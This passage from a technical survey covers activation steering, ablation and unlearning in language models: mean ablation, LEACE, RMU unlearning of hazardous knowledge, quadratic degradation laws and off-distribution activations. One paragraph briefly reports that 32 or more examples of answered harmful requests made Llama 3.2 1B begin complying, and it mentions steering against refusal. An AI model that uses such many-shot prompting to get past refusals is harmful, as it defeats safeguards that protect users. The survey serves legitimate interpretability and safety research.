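Full ablation sets the component along u to zero, which may be a strange value for the model. Suppose the component is between 10 and 14 on all ordinary text. Zero is then a value that the later layers have never received, and the model may do badly for that reason rather than because it lost information. Mean ablation avoids this by setting the component to its average instead:

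h − ((h − μ)·u)u

where μ is the mean activation. In the example, every token ends up with a component of 12. The model still can't tell tokens apart along u, but the value itself is ordinary. The mean isn't always safe, however. If the component is near 4 when a concept is absent and near 20 when it is present, the average of 12 may never occur in practice.

*LEACE* (2023) provably prevents every linear classifier from detecting a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. It replaces the component it removes with that component's mean. Mean projection uses averages only to find its directions, then sets the components along them to zero. In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' BERT experiments, LEACE did less damage than mean projection for all three properties. For grammatical relations, accuracy fell to 87% with LEACE and to 79% with mean projection. This fits the idea that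 setting components to zero does more damage than setting them to their mean, but the two methods also project differently, so the mean may explain only part of the gap.

*LEACE* also erased part-of-speech information at every layer of larger models, from the LLaMA and Pythia families. Here too, erasing random subspaces did far less harm than erasing that information, and an older method without the mean correction did more harm than LEACE.

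### Scrambling activations on purpose

Some researchers use the damage from off-target activations for machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained model lose specific knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced several thousand multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, along with a method for unlearning that knowledge. An early version of the method pushed activations along a steering vector from "expert" to "novice". Its successor, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), uses a random direction.

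RMU trains the model to minimise the sum of two terms:

‖h′ − cu‖² on hazardous text, plus w‖h′ − h‖² on ordinary text

where h is the original model's activation at a chosen layer, h′ the retrained model's, and u a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout. The first term pulls every activation on hazardous text towards the same meaningless target of length c. The second keeps activations on other text, usually Wikipedia, where they were, and w sets its weight. If training succeeds, later layers can hardly distinguish one hazardous token from another, so the model answers wrongly or writes nonsense. Ordinary steering shifts activations but keeps the differences between them.

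In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) argue that a larger c makes the model's next-token scores more random. Their derivation supports this only loosely, because the later layers are too non-linear to analyse exactly. They also found that RMU fails when activations are longer than c, which happens in middle and late layers. Their fix, Adaptive RMU, adjusts c to the length of the activations, much as η does for steering.

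If the coefficient c is too small, the model keeps the hazardous knowledge. A larger c requires a bigger change on hazardous text, which is harder to achieve without affecting other text, so c has to be balanced against w. The workable range seems narrow. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) reports that most combinations of settings either left the model unaffected or significantly harmed its general performance. For Llama 3 8B, it searched values of w from 1 to 10,000 and settled on 1,000.

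With good settings, a method close to RMU lowered Zephyr 7B's accuracy on the hazardous questions from 54.4% to 25.6%, about what guessing would give, while MMLU fell by only 2.5 points. But MMLU averages over 57 subjects, which can hide a large loss in a few of them. If five subjects close to the forgotten topic each lost 30 points and the rest lost nothing, the average would fall by just 2.6 points. The measured damage therefore depends heavily on which subjects are tested. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) concentrates on MMLU subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) instead uses high-school history and geography, human aging and college computer science, where damage from unlearning biology is less likely to show.

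Later work did find spillover. According to *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025), a single token from the forgotten topic in an otherwise ordinary question can make models of this type misbehave. *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* suggests that the forgetting itself is mostly superficial.

Newer methods are designed to confine the damage. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) displaces activations mainly along the dimensions that matter for the forgotten topic. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* uses a projection to separate forgetting from retained skills and reports more forgetting than RMU with slightly higher MMLU scores.

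### Adding and removing in the same models

*Beyond Forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers to directly compare addition and ablation. They trained models with a two-part loss like RMU's but changed the target on hazardous text. In one version the target was the original activation plus a vector, and in the other it was the original activation with a component removed. They used either a random direction or one linked to truthfulness.

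| | Zephyr 7B: MMLU | Zephyr 7B: hazardous questions | Mistral 7B: MMLU | Mistral 7B: hazardous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 58.4% | 54.4% | 59.6% | 55.7% |
| Random direction added | 55.9% | 25.6% | 53.6% | 25.5% |
| Truthfulness added | 54.9% | 28.2% | 53.0% | 25.0% |
| Random direction removed | 57.7% | 50.2% | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Truthfulness removed | 52.0% | 32.9% | 50.2% | 29.7% |

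The choice of direction hardly mattered for addition, since both vectors destroyed performance on the hazardous questions, but it mattered greatly for ablation, as it did in BERT. Removing the truthfulness direction also lowered MMLU scores more than adding it did, even though removing it produced less forgetting. So ablation isn't safer just because the size of its change is limited.

Random ablation did more damage in the sentiment experiments, where it lowered MMLU scores by 3 to 5 points and accuracy on the hazardous questions by 12 to 17. This may be because the training target allows any positive β. When β is above 1, the formula reverses the component instead of just removing it, and the change can exceed the limit for ordinary ablation.

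Removing a single direction can nearly eliminate a skill. In Qwen2.5 7B, Dang and colleagues (2026) found a direction that distinguished maths prompts containing five worked examples from prompts with none. The unmodified model solved 81.8% of GSM8K problems when given the examples. After training that removed this direction from its activations on hazardous text, the model solved 1.4%, and its MMLU score fell from 71.8% to 57.1%. Removing a random direction instead left MMLU at 71.2%. The training was supposed to change activations only on hazardous text, but it also affected mathematics.

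Dang and colleagues also added or removed the truthfulness direction while the models ran, without training. As they increased the strength, scores on MMLU and on the hazardous questions either stayed the same or fell together, so vectors alone didn't produce selective forgetting. The trained models' selectivity probably comes from the part of the loss that preserves activations on ordinary text.

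Adding a random vector at run time can also change behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one such vector, added at high strengths, lowered a measure of social events in the open model OLMo's stories by 7 to 8 percentage points. The experiment used only one random direction, so it is weak evidence of how common such effects are.

### Vectors, LoRA and weight edits

The comparison that bears most directly on a shared cause is by Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*. They compared steering vectors with two ways of changing weights. LoRA adds a small trainable update, the product of two thin matrices, to a weight matrix that otherwise stays fixed. A local weight edit retrains a matrix in one part of the model and leaves everything else unchanged. All three fit one formula for a linear step in the network:

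output = (W + αΔW)x + (b + αΔb)

where x is the input to the step, W its weights, b its constant term, and α the strength. A steering vector changes only b, LoRA changes only W, and a local edit changes both. The change from a steering vector is therefore the same for every input, while the changes from the other two depend on x.

Xu and colleagues varied α in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, one layer at a time, for psychopathy, power-seeking and ten everyday concepts. For each prompt they had a pair of answers, one that showed the concept and one that didn't, such as a glowing and a scathing restaurant review. They compared the probabilities P₊ and P₋ that the model gave to these answers:

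preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Preference rises when the model gives the answer with the concept more probability relative to the other answer. Utility falls when the model gives less probability to both answers, as it would if it started producing gibberish.

The curves had nearly the same shape for all three interventions. Preference first rose linearly with α, then levelled off. Utility was highest near α = 0, stayed close to its maximum over a narrow range, then declined and levelled off. In some cases, a small intervention slightly raised utility.

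How an intervention was trained affected its score more than its form did. For the everyday concepts in Gemma, Xu and colleagues combined ratings of concept, relevance and fluency into a score from 0 to 2. With a standard training objective, the local edit scored 1.45, LoRA 1.52 and the steering vector 1.45. An untrained difference-of-means vector scored only 1.06. So the weakness of simple steering vectors doesn't apply to all methods that add vectors. These scores come from just 80 test prompts, too few to rank the trained methods.

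The similar curves are limited evidence. The utility measure uses only two prepared answers, so it would also fall if the model wrote a different but equally good review, and Xu and colleagues didn't check it against a benchmark such as MMLU. A given α also means something different for each method, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, not the amounts of damage. The paper's mathematical model fits most curves with R² above 0.95, but it has separate parameters for positive and negative strengths, and a model that flexible could fit many smooth curves with a single peak.

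Still, if fixed vectors and input-dependent weight changes degrade the model in the same way, the cause is probably how later layers respond to a changed residual stream, not how the change was made. Xu and colleagues attribute the degradation to activations leaving the region that the model can handle. A less specific explanation would also fit: training tuned the original weights at α = 0, so almost any large enough change should make the model worse.

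Their comparison did not include ablation, but ablation fits the same formula. Removing u from the output of a linear step is a weight edit with ΔW = −uuᵀW and Δb = −(u·b)u, and full ablation corresponds to α = 1. Its curve would therefore stop at 1, perhaps before the steep part. Ablating many directions, or setting a direction to zero when zero is an unnatural value for it, may well do harm for the same reason as a long steering vector. But the BERT experiments point to a second cause, largely unrelated to the size of the change. Removing a few dozen targeted directions lowered performance by up to 29 points, while removing the same number of random ones had almost no effect, because the model was using the information in the targeted directions.

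## Why do small pushes cost little and large ones a lot?

Training leaves a language model close to a point where small changes barely affect its prediction error. Near that point, the damage from steering grows with the square of the strength α, while the target behaviour grows roughly in proportion to α. Doubling a weak push therefore about doubles the benefit and quadruples the damage.

### Why the cost starts out quadratic

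Let L(α) be a model's cross-entropy on ordinary text under steering of strength α. For small α, it is approximately

L(0) + L′(0)α + ½L″(0)α²

where L′(0) is the slope of the loss at zero strength and L″(0) is its curvature. Adding the same vector to every activation at a layer has the same effect as changing a constant term in the network. If training has found the best value for that constant, a small change in either direction can't lower the loss. The slope is then zero and only the squared term remains, so a push one tenth as strong does one hundredth of the damage.

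Real models meet this condition only roughly. Training stops before reaching an exact minimum, and many models have no trainable constant at the layers where researchers steer. Chat models are also trained further, on objectives other than predicting text.

A second argument needs no assumption about training. It looks at how far steering moves the model's predictions, whether or not they were any good to begin with. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average of the log-ratio between two sets of probabilities. It is zero when the two sets are equal and positive otherwise, so it always has its minimum at α = 0. For a vector added just before the model's final matrix, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, show that the divergence is approximately

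½ Var(s)

where s is the change in each token's logit and the variance weights tokens by their unsteered probabilities. If every logit rises by the same amount, the variance is zero and the predictions don't change. Doubling the vector doubles every s and so quadruples the variance. The approximation is only reliable for small pushes. The divergence also counts every change in the predictions, including the intended one, so it isn't a measure of harm.

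### A linear gain and a quadratic cost

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, proved one theorem about the benefit of steering and another about its cost. The first concerns a behaviour score B, the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, which runs from −1 to 1. If B₀ is the score without steering, then

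B(α) ≥ tanh(½Δλα + arctanh B₀)

Here λ is how far the activation after the last layer moves per unit of α, and Δ is how cleanly that movement separates aligned answers from misaligned ones. (The theorem omits the ½ that appears at the end of its proof, but this omission only rescales α.) The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that is nearly straight in the middle.

The theorem assumes that the last activation moves in proportion to α and that this movement favours every aligned answer over every misaligned one. Wolf and colleagues also prove a version that allows some exceptions to the second assumption.

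The effect of a small push depends on the model's starting score, B₀. The slope of the curve at α = 0 is proportional to 1 − B₀², which is 0.75 for a model with a score of −0.5 but only 0.02 for one with a score of −0.99. The second model, which almost never shows the behaviour, responds nearly 40 times more weakly at first, so it may not have a favourable trade-off at low strength.

The second theorem concerns questions that have nothing to do with the target behaviour. It assumes that the push shifts the logits of the plausible answers at random, with no preference for the right one. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.8 and two wrong answers have 0.1 each. Relative to the right answer, the push raises one wrong answer's logit by x and lowers the other's by x. The probability of the right answer becomes

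0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1eˣ + 0.1e⁻ˣ)

which is 0.78 for x = 0.5, 0.72 for x = 1 and 0.52 for x = 2. The losses are 2, 8 and 28 points, so each doubling of the push roughly quadruples the loss. This happens because the exponential function curves upwards: the wrong answer that benefits gains slightly more than the other one loses.

The general result is an upper bound on the probability of the right answer:

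P(α) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + k(1 − P₀)(1 + ½c²α²))

where P₀ is the probability without steering, c sets how fast the bound falls, and k is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the question. The bound falls with α² at first, and for large α it shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/α².

This doesn't apply to every question. With T plausible answers, it holds with probability 1 − 2/T, which is 80% for ten answers but only 50% for a four-option test. In the remaining cases, all the wrong answers move to the same side of the right one, so the probability of the right answer approaches either 1 or 0 as α grows. On average, accuracy tends to 1/N for N options, the same as guessing.

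Wolf and colleagues tested both theorems on Llama 2 13B. They steered the base model towards harmless and non-racist answers, and the chat version towards harmful and racist ones. The behaviour scores followed tanh-like curves, and a strength of α = 2.5 was enough to turn them from negative to positive. With the same vectors, the probability of the right answer on three MMLU subjects peaked near α = 0 and fell on both sides, but the loss at α = 2.5 was modest. Scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, also peaked near zero.

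The theorems predicted the shapes of the curves better than their sizes. Fitting the behaviour curves gave Δλ values of 0.5 to 3, while measuring Δλ directly from the activations gave 0.1 to 0.4. For c, the fits gave 0.33 to 0.66 and the direct estimates gave 0.1 to 0.4. Researchers therefore couldn't use these measurements to calculate a safe strength in advance.

The assumption of random shifts held up fairly well when tested. Among the ten most likely tokens, the logit changes relative to the right answer were approximately normally distributed, with a spread that grew in proportion to α. But the shifts can't be random for every vector. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering that makes models attend to the logical form of an argument rather than its content. The steering targeted neither factual tasks nor formal logic,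 but it sharply reduced performance on factual tasks and often harmed formal logic less.

Independent evidence supports the first theorem's S-shape. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it agreed with statements typical of personas such as a psychopath or a narcissist, while varying the steering strength and the number of example answers in the prompt. Within a moderate range of strengths, the log-odds of a persona-matching answer rose linearly with strength, so the probability followed an S-curve. The examples added separately to the log-odds. A formula with four fitted numbers predicted the model's answers at held-out strengths with a correlation of 0.98.

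Bigelow and colleagues also found that the pattern stopped holding when they steered too hard. It held over a range of steering strengths about twice as wide for the psychopathic and narcissistic personas as for two nihilistic ones.

### What happens to individual tokens

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a model simple enough to solve exactly. It consists of a freely trained vector for each context and one matrix that turns the vector into logits, with no attention or layers. A concept is a set of tokens, such as all lower-case letters, and each context contains tokens from a single concept. They assume perfect training, so the model's predictions equal the frequencies in its training data.

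Each token z then has a number M(z), its log-odds. This is the token's average log-probability after contexts that show the target concept, minus its average log-probability after the contrasting ones. Log-odds of 1 mean that the token is typically about 2.7 times as likely when the concept is present. Steering changes the token's probability p(z) to

p(z)e^{αM(z)} / Z(α)

where Z(α) is the sum of the numerators over all tokens, so that the probabilities still add up to 1.

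A token's probability rises with the steering strength α as long as its log-odds are above the current average. But steering shifts probability towards tokens with high log-odds, which raises the average until it exceeds the log-odds of all but the highest tokens. Most tokens therefore become more likely up to some strength and then less likely. Tokens that belong to the target concept peak later than the others, and their total probability keeps rising with α along an S-shaped curve.

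The increase in cross-entropy for small α is

½ Var(M) α²

averaged over contexts, with tokens again weighted by their unsteered probabilities. It is a special case of the result for KL divergence above, because in this model αM(z) is the change in the token's logit, up to a constant shared by all tokens.

To test the approximation, suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and log-odds 1, 0 and −1. The mean log-odds are 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the mean of their squares is 0.7, so the variance is 0.7 − 0.09 = 0.61. The formula gives an increase of 0.305α² nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms), and the exact increase is log Z(α) − 0.3α.

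| α | A | B | C | Increase by the formula | Exact increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.535 | 0.290 | 0.175 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.662 | 0.241 | 0.097 | 0.076 | 0.070 |
| 1 | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 | 0.305 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 7.625 | 2.811 |

The exact perplexity increases at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 are 0.3%, 7% and 28%. Raj measured a 6.6% increase under a 3-point budget, which corresponds to 0.064 nats.

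Even in this simple model, the quadratic formula overshoots at higher strengths because the variance doesn't stay constant. As A becomes dominant, the tokens the model might pick vary less, and the variance falls from 0.61 to 0.28 by α = 1. Beyond that, the loss grows almost linearly, by about 0.7 nats per unit of α.

Token B's probability only falls in the table, but it would rise first with a prompt that gave the three tokens starting probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The same vector would then raise B to 0.38 at α = 0.9 before lowering it. A fixed strength can therefore be past the peak for one prompt and short of it for another, which is one argument for adapting α to the prompt.

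### Tests on eleven models

Real transformers have many layers after the point of steering, so the toy model's predictions may not hold for them. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested those predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B, including versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. They steered towards 12 concepts, such as joy, evil, lying and mathematics.

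The prediction about cross-entropy matched the results best. On a million tokens of web text, the loss was U-shaped around α = 0 in every model. The probabilities of individual tokens also rose and fell as predicted when the vector was added at a middle or late layer. When it was added at an early layer, the tokens that came to dominate were often unrelated to the concept. The toy model requires the dominant tokens to be the ones with the most extreme log-odds, which was true at the last layer but generally not at early or middle layers. This would be expected if the theory describes the network's final step well and the earlier steps less well.

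Most of the concept curves were S-shaped, but some dipped before rising again. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced one of these dips to the judge model. When they steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the judge scored words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge a stricter instruction removed most of the early spike that caused the dip.

In the main tests, the judge also accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence. A curve that keeps rising at high strengths may therefore reflect only repeated keywords. This could explain why Braun and colleagues, who steered summaries towards a topic, instead saw topic scores decline once the text became incoherent.

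MMLU scores also fell as α increased, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues report that test for a single concept, evil.

### When the vector drowns out the prompt

In the toy model, the loss grows without limit as α increases. In a transformer it levels off, because the final normalization layer rescales the activation before the model computes its logits. After steering at some layer, the logits are

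LN(h + αv + R(α)) Wᵀ

where h is the original activation, R(α) is everything that later layers add, W is the final matrix and LN is the normalization. Later layers also read only normalized activations, so R(α) stays below a fixed size however large α becomes. The term αv has no such limit and eventually dwarfs the other two. The logits then approach LN(v)Wᵀ, which doesn't depend on the prompt.

A model in this state gives the same next-token probabilities after a maths problem as after a poem. Its cross-entropy can't get much worse because its predictions have stopped changing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues observed this plateau in their experiments. The fixed predictions also explain why strongly steered models repeat words related to the concept. At α = 200, words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" were among the most likely next tokens for models steered towards joy. On a multiple-choice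 test, a model in this state chooses the same letter every time, which scores about 25% with four options if the right answers are evenly spread. Wolf and colleagues reach the same figure using a different argument.

The limit also undermines one of Wolf and colleagues' conclusions. They argue that a strong enough push guarantees an aligned answer to any prompt, even an adversarial one. The guarantee requires the last activation to keep moving in proportion to α, but they confirmed this only for small strengths. With normalization, the model's output instead approaches whichever tokens the vector makes most likely. If the model only repeated the word "safe", it would never give harmful instructions, but few people would call it aligned.

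### Does steering always hurt?

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. This is true in their toy model because they assume perfect training and measure the loss on the training data, where the predictions are already exactly right and no change can improve them.

The derivation allows a small push to improve an imperfectly trained model. For such a model, the slope of the loss at α = 0 is the mean log-odds under the model's predictions minus the mean log-odds in the actual text. If the text uses the concept's tokens more often than the model predicts, the slope is negative, and a small push toward the concept lowers the loss.

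Suppose the model still gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but their true frequencies are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. The mean log-odds are 0.3 for the model and 0.45 for the text, so the loss starts with a slope of −0.15. Steering with α = 0.25 lowers the loss by 0.019 nats. The benefit is gone by about α = 0.54, and at α = 1 the loss is 0.10 nats higher than without steering. Steering in the opposite direction raises the loss from the start, by 0.057 nats at α = −0.25.

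Experiments show the same pattern. Yang and colleagues saw small gains on unrelated tests, but these disappeared when they reversed the direction, whereas purely quadratic degradation would be the same both ways. The formula also explains why Turner and colleagues' wedding vector lowered perplexity on sentences about weddings, since such text contains more of the concept than the model predicts.

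*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports better commonsense and mathematical reasoning after steering at most 100 individual entries of a model's activations. However, the average gain of 1.85 points on Llama 2 7B Chat is relative to another steering method, so it doesn't show that the steered model beat the unsteered one.

The theorem by Wolf and colleagues doesn't rule out a gain from mild steering either, because it gives an upper bound on performance, and at α = 0 that bound is usually above the model's actual performance. If the right answer has a probability of 0.6 and k is 0.45, a plausible value given their estimates, the bound at α = 0 is 0.77. Mild steering could then raise the probability by up to 17 percentage points without violating the theorem.

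Benchmark accuracy can also rise while cross-entropy gets worse, if a few answers happen to change from wrong to right. Occasional benchmark gains therefore don't contradict the U-shaped curves on web text.

### How far the quadratic law goes

The law gives the shape of the curve near zero, but the curve's width depends on the direction of the push. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the calculation in *FishBack* to vectors added at a middle layer. For a small push δ, the divergence from the unsteered predictions is approximately ½δᵀGδ, where the matrix G combines the effect of the later layers on the push with the sensitivity of the final probabilities. They computed G exactly for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 entries. Its eigenvalues, which measure how much equally large pushes in different directions change the predictions, fell by more than six orders of magnitude within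 the first few hundred directions.

Two pushes of equal length can therefore differ a millionfold in how much they change the predictions. Because the change grows with the square of the length, the push with the smaller effect would then have to be a thousand times longer to match the other, if the approximation held that far. So two vectors can both follow the quadratic law and still have very different safe ranges, even in terms of relative strength η.

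A loss that grows with the square of steering strength can easily look like a threshold. If steering lowers accuracy by 4 points at some strength, it should lower it by 1 point at half that strength and by a quarter of a point at a quarter of it. Most benchmarks are too noisy to detect losses that small, so the curve appears flat until it suddenly drops. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that fluency was largely intact at strengths of 0.4 to 0.6 and clearly worse only from 0.8. A quadratic loss would grow by a factor of 2.6 between 0.5 and 0.8, which might be enough to make the decline look sudden. On Llama 3.3 70B, the gentlest method in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) stayed within about 3 MMLU points of the unsteered model at its working strengths, but a small loss at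 one strength doesn't show how close the steep part of the curve is.

This explanation doesn't account for some abrupt collapses, such as the jump from somewhat shorter answers to empty ones in Bhandari and Wade's experiments. Part of the reason may be that errors build up over an answer, while the theories above mostly consider one token at a time. Wolf and colleagues extend their bounds to longer answers by applying them at every step, but this requires the same assumptions to hold after the model has started making errors.

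The network may also respond abruptly. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that gradually changed the activation just after the first layer from one prompt's to another's. The output barely changed for most of the way, then changed sharply at a boundary. These boundaries were absent in untrained models and became sharper with more training and larger model size.

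Within one of these regions, the curvature is close to zero, so measurements at small α would be almost useless for locating the boundary. The smooth curves in other experiments are consistent with this because they average over many prompts, each of which may reach its boundary at a different strength. But it isn't clear that steering crosses boundaries of this kind. The experiments on these regions moved between activations that real prompts had produced, whereas a long steering vector can produce activations that no prompt would.

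## Do strong interventions create internal states the model never learned to handle?

During training, a model's later layers receive only the activations that its earlier layers compute from text. Steering adds a vector that those earlier layers did not compute, and if the vector is long enough, the sum may be unlike anything that occurred in training. According to the off-distribution explanation, this causes the loss of capability, because the later layers were never trained on such activations and may process them badly.

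Like the quadratic law, this explanation predicts that weak steering does little damage. But it also predicts that moving a steered activation back into the range the model normally produces should improve the text, even if the activation ends up far from where it started.

### The region that ordinary text fills

An activation with 4,096 entries could in principle be any point in a 4,096-dimensional space. In practice, the activations that text produces seem to gather in a much smaller region, which researchers call the activation manifold. (In mathematics, a manifold is a smooth curve or surface of any dimension, but here the word often means just the region.)

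Parts of the region are curved. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that bell curve. When they moved the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the spread fixed, the model's activations followed a smooth but clearly curved path.

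When ordinary activations lie along a curve, steering in a straight line can move an activation off the curve slowly at first. Suppose the curve is a circle of radius 10 and the steering vector is tangent to it at the starting activation. By Pythagoras, a push of length t leaves the activation √(100 + t²) − 10 away from the circle. This distance is 0.2 for t = 2, 0.8 for t = 4, 4.1 for t = 10 and 12.4 for t = 20, so doubling a short push roughly quadruples the distance. If the vector points straight out of the circle, the distance grows in proportion to t from the start.

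### A formula for declining validity

Xu and colleagues turned the idea into a formula. They assume that activations from inputs the model handles well nearly always lie close to some region, and that an activation's "validity", a number between 0 and 1, falls as it moves away. They write the average validity at strength α as

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

where α₀ is the strength at which the activation is closest to the region, L sets how far a push can go before validity drops, and p sets how steeply it drops. With α₀ = 0, L = 100 and p = 1, validity is 0.8 at α = 5, 0.5 at α = 10 and 0.2 at α = 20.

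Their measure of utility, based on how much probability the model gives to two sensible answers, is then βD(α) + b, where β and b are constants. Preference for the target concept is (aα + c)D(α) + d. The push raises preference in proportion to α, but falling validity weakens the effect, so the curve bends. The utility formula has no term for the push itself because Xu and colleagues rule out entanglement by assuming that the steering direction doesn't overlap with the direction that carries utility.

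The fits are close, with R² between 0.96 and 0.99 for utility and between 0.83 and 0.99 for preference across two models, three datasets and seven ways of training or building the intervention. But Xu and colleagues never measured how far any activation was from the region. They chose α₀, L and p to match the curves, with separate values for positive and negative strengths. Together with β and b, this gives each utility curve eight adjustable numbers, so a close fit is weak evidence.

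A good fit near α = 0 also can't distinguish the formula from a simpler explanation. When α₀ is zero and α is small, D(α) is approximately 1 − pα²/L, and a model near its training optimum would show the same quadratic shape with no region involved.

A harder test is to fit the curve on one set of prompts and use it to predict utility on another. For steering vectors, R² was at least 0.96 in 17 of 18 cases and 0.37 in the other. For local weight edits, R² was sometimes negative, meaning the average of the new data would have predicted utility better. The steering results suggest that each vector's effect on utility follows a stable curve in a given model, but they don't identify the cause.

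In some cases utility peaked slightly away from α = 0, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the unsteered activation may lie a little off the region in those cases. This is odd, because ordinary text produced those activations. The suggestion makes sense if the region contains only the activations that the model handles best, but then "off the region" nearly means "handled badly", and the explanation risks becoming circular.

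### No prompt produces a steered activation

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability one, steering produces activations that no prompt could produce. A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. The activations these prompts produce at a given layer are therefore points with gaps between them.

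The proof treats the squared distance between a steered activation and another prompt's activation as a function of the model's weights. For many standard transformers this function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have probability zero of falling in. Mishra and colleagues construct one choice of weights for which the distance isn't zero, so for randomly drawn weights it is nonzero with probability 1. An earlier result about training extends this conclusion to trained weights.

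The theorem applies to difference-of-means vectors with at least two prompts in each mean. Even a vector designed to produce exactly another prompt's activation at one token almost surely fails to do so at the next.

This result can't explain why damage depends on strength, so it doesn't prove the off-distribution explanation. The proof sets α to 1 for convenience but works for any nonzero value. Adding a vector a billionth as long as the activation would also move the activation into a gap, but it would do no noticeable harm. The explanation depends on how far a steered activation is from ordinary ones, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work.

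Their experiments offer some hints. They used an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. In three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, it recovered prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token with steered ones. When they made it accept the token with the nearest activations, it usually returned the original prompt, even at high steering strengths. So strong steering usually didn't bring the activations closer to those of another prompt of the same length than to those of the original.

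They also looked for ordinary prompts that have the same effect as steering against refusal. They put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new request. With 32 or more examples, Llama 3.2 1B began to comply, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. The model could evidently reach the same behaviour through activations quite unlike the steered ones.

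### Cleaning steered activations

The most direct test is to pull steered activations back towards ordinary ones. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, built a network for this purpose. They trained it on a billion activations from the middle layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and trained another for an 8-billion-parameter one. Each is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. In training, it receives

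z = (1 − t)h + tε

where h is a real activation (rescaled to a standard range), ε is random noise and t is the share of noise, and it learns to remove the noise.

Luo and colleagues clean a steered activation by mixing it half and half with noise and then using the network to remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise destroys fine detail, which the network replaces with detail typical of real activations. Broad features, including the steered concept, mostly survive. The procedure does little harm on its own. Cleaning unsteered activations in the 8-billion-parameter base model raised the model's loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for rebuilding them with a sparse autoencoder.

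Cleaning let Luo and colleagues steer harder for the same fluency. When they steered the 8-billion-parameter chat model towards an evil persona, ordinary steering at strength 2 and cleaned steering at strength 3 both scored 34 out of 100 for fluency. At equal fluency, the cleaned answers showed more of the target trait for all three personas tested. They found a similar improvement in the base model with 500 randomly chosen sparse autoencoder features. Under ordinary steering towards positive sentiment, the base model continued "as a young child" by repeating that the writer was a very good student. With cleaning and a steering vector a third longer, it wrote about a childhood fascination with a story.

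Cleaning seems to do more than weaken the steering by removing part of the steering vector, because weaker steering without cleaning expressed less of the concept at the same fluency. Two other findings also favour the off-distribution explanation. Cleaning helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation (η ≥ 1), where activations should be most abnormal. And when Luo and colleagues trained cleaning networks of 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters, those that modelled real activations more accurately also produced better steered text.

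This experiment is better evidence than the curve fits because it changes how ordinary the activations are and measures the effect. But it measures only concept and fluency scores, mostly from a judge model, and doesn't test mathematics or knowledge under steering. Cleaning improved the trade-off but didn't remove it, since a fluency score of 34 is still poor. Cleaning also probably restores several properties at once, including the activation's length, so the experiment doesn't show which abnormality causes the harm.

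The network also cleans each token's activation separately, without access to the rest of the text. It can make an activation typical of text in general, but it can't ensure that the activation suits the prompt. For example, an ordinary activation from a question about France would be wrong for a question about Spain.

### Following the curve

Another approach is to steer along the curve from the start. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, did this in Llama 3.1 8B with simple questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" For each possible answer, they averaged the activations from all questions with that answer, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The averages for the days of the week form a loop.

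They then moved the activation from one average to another, say from Tuesday's to Friday's, either in a straight line or along the curve. At 50 points on each path, they compared the model's output probabilities with those it gives without intervention. They measured the difference between two sets of probabilities p and q as −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when the two are identical. The table gives the total difference over each path, comparing each point with the nearest output the model gives without intervention.

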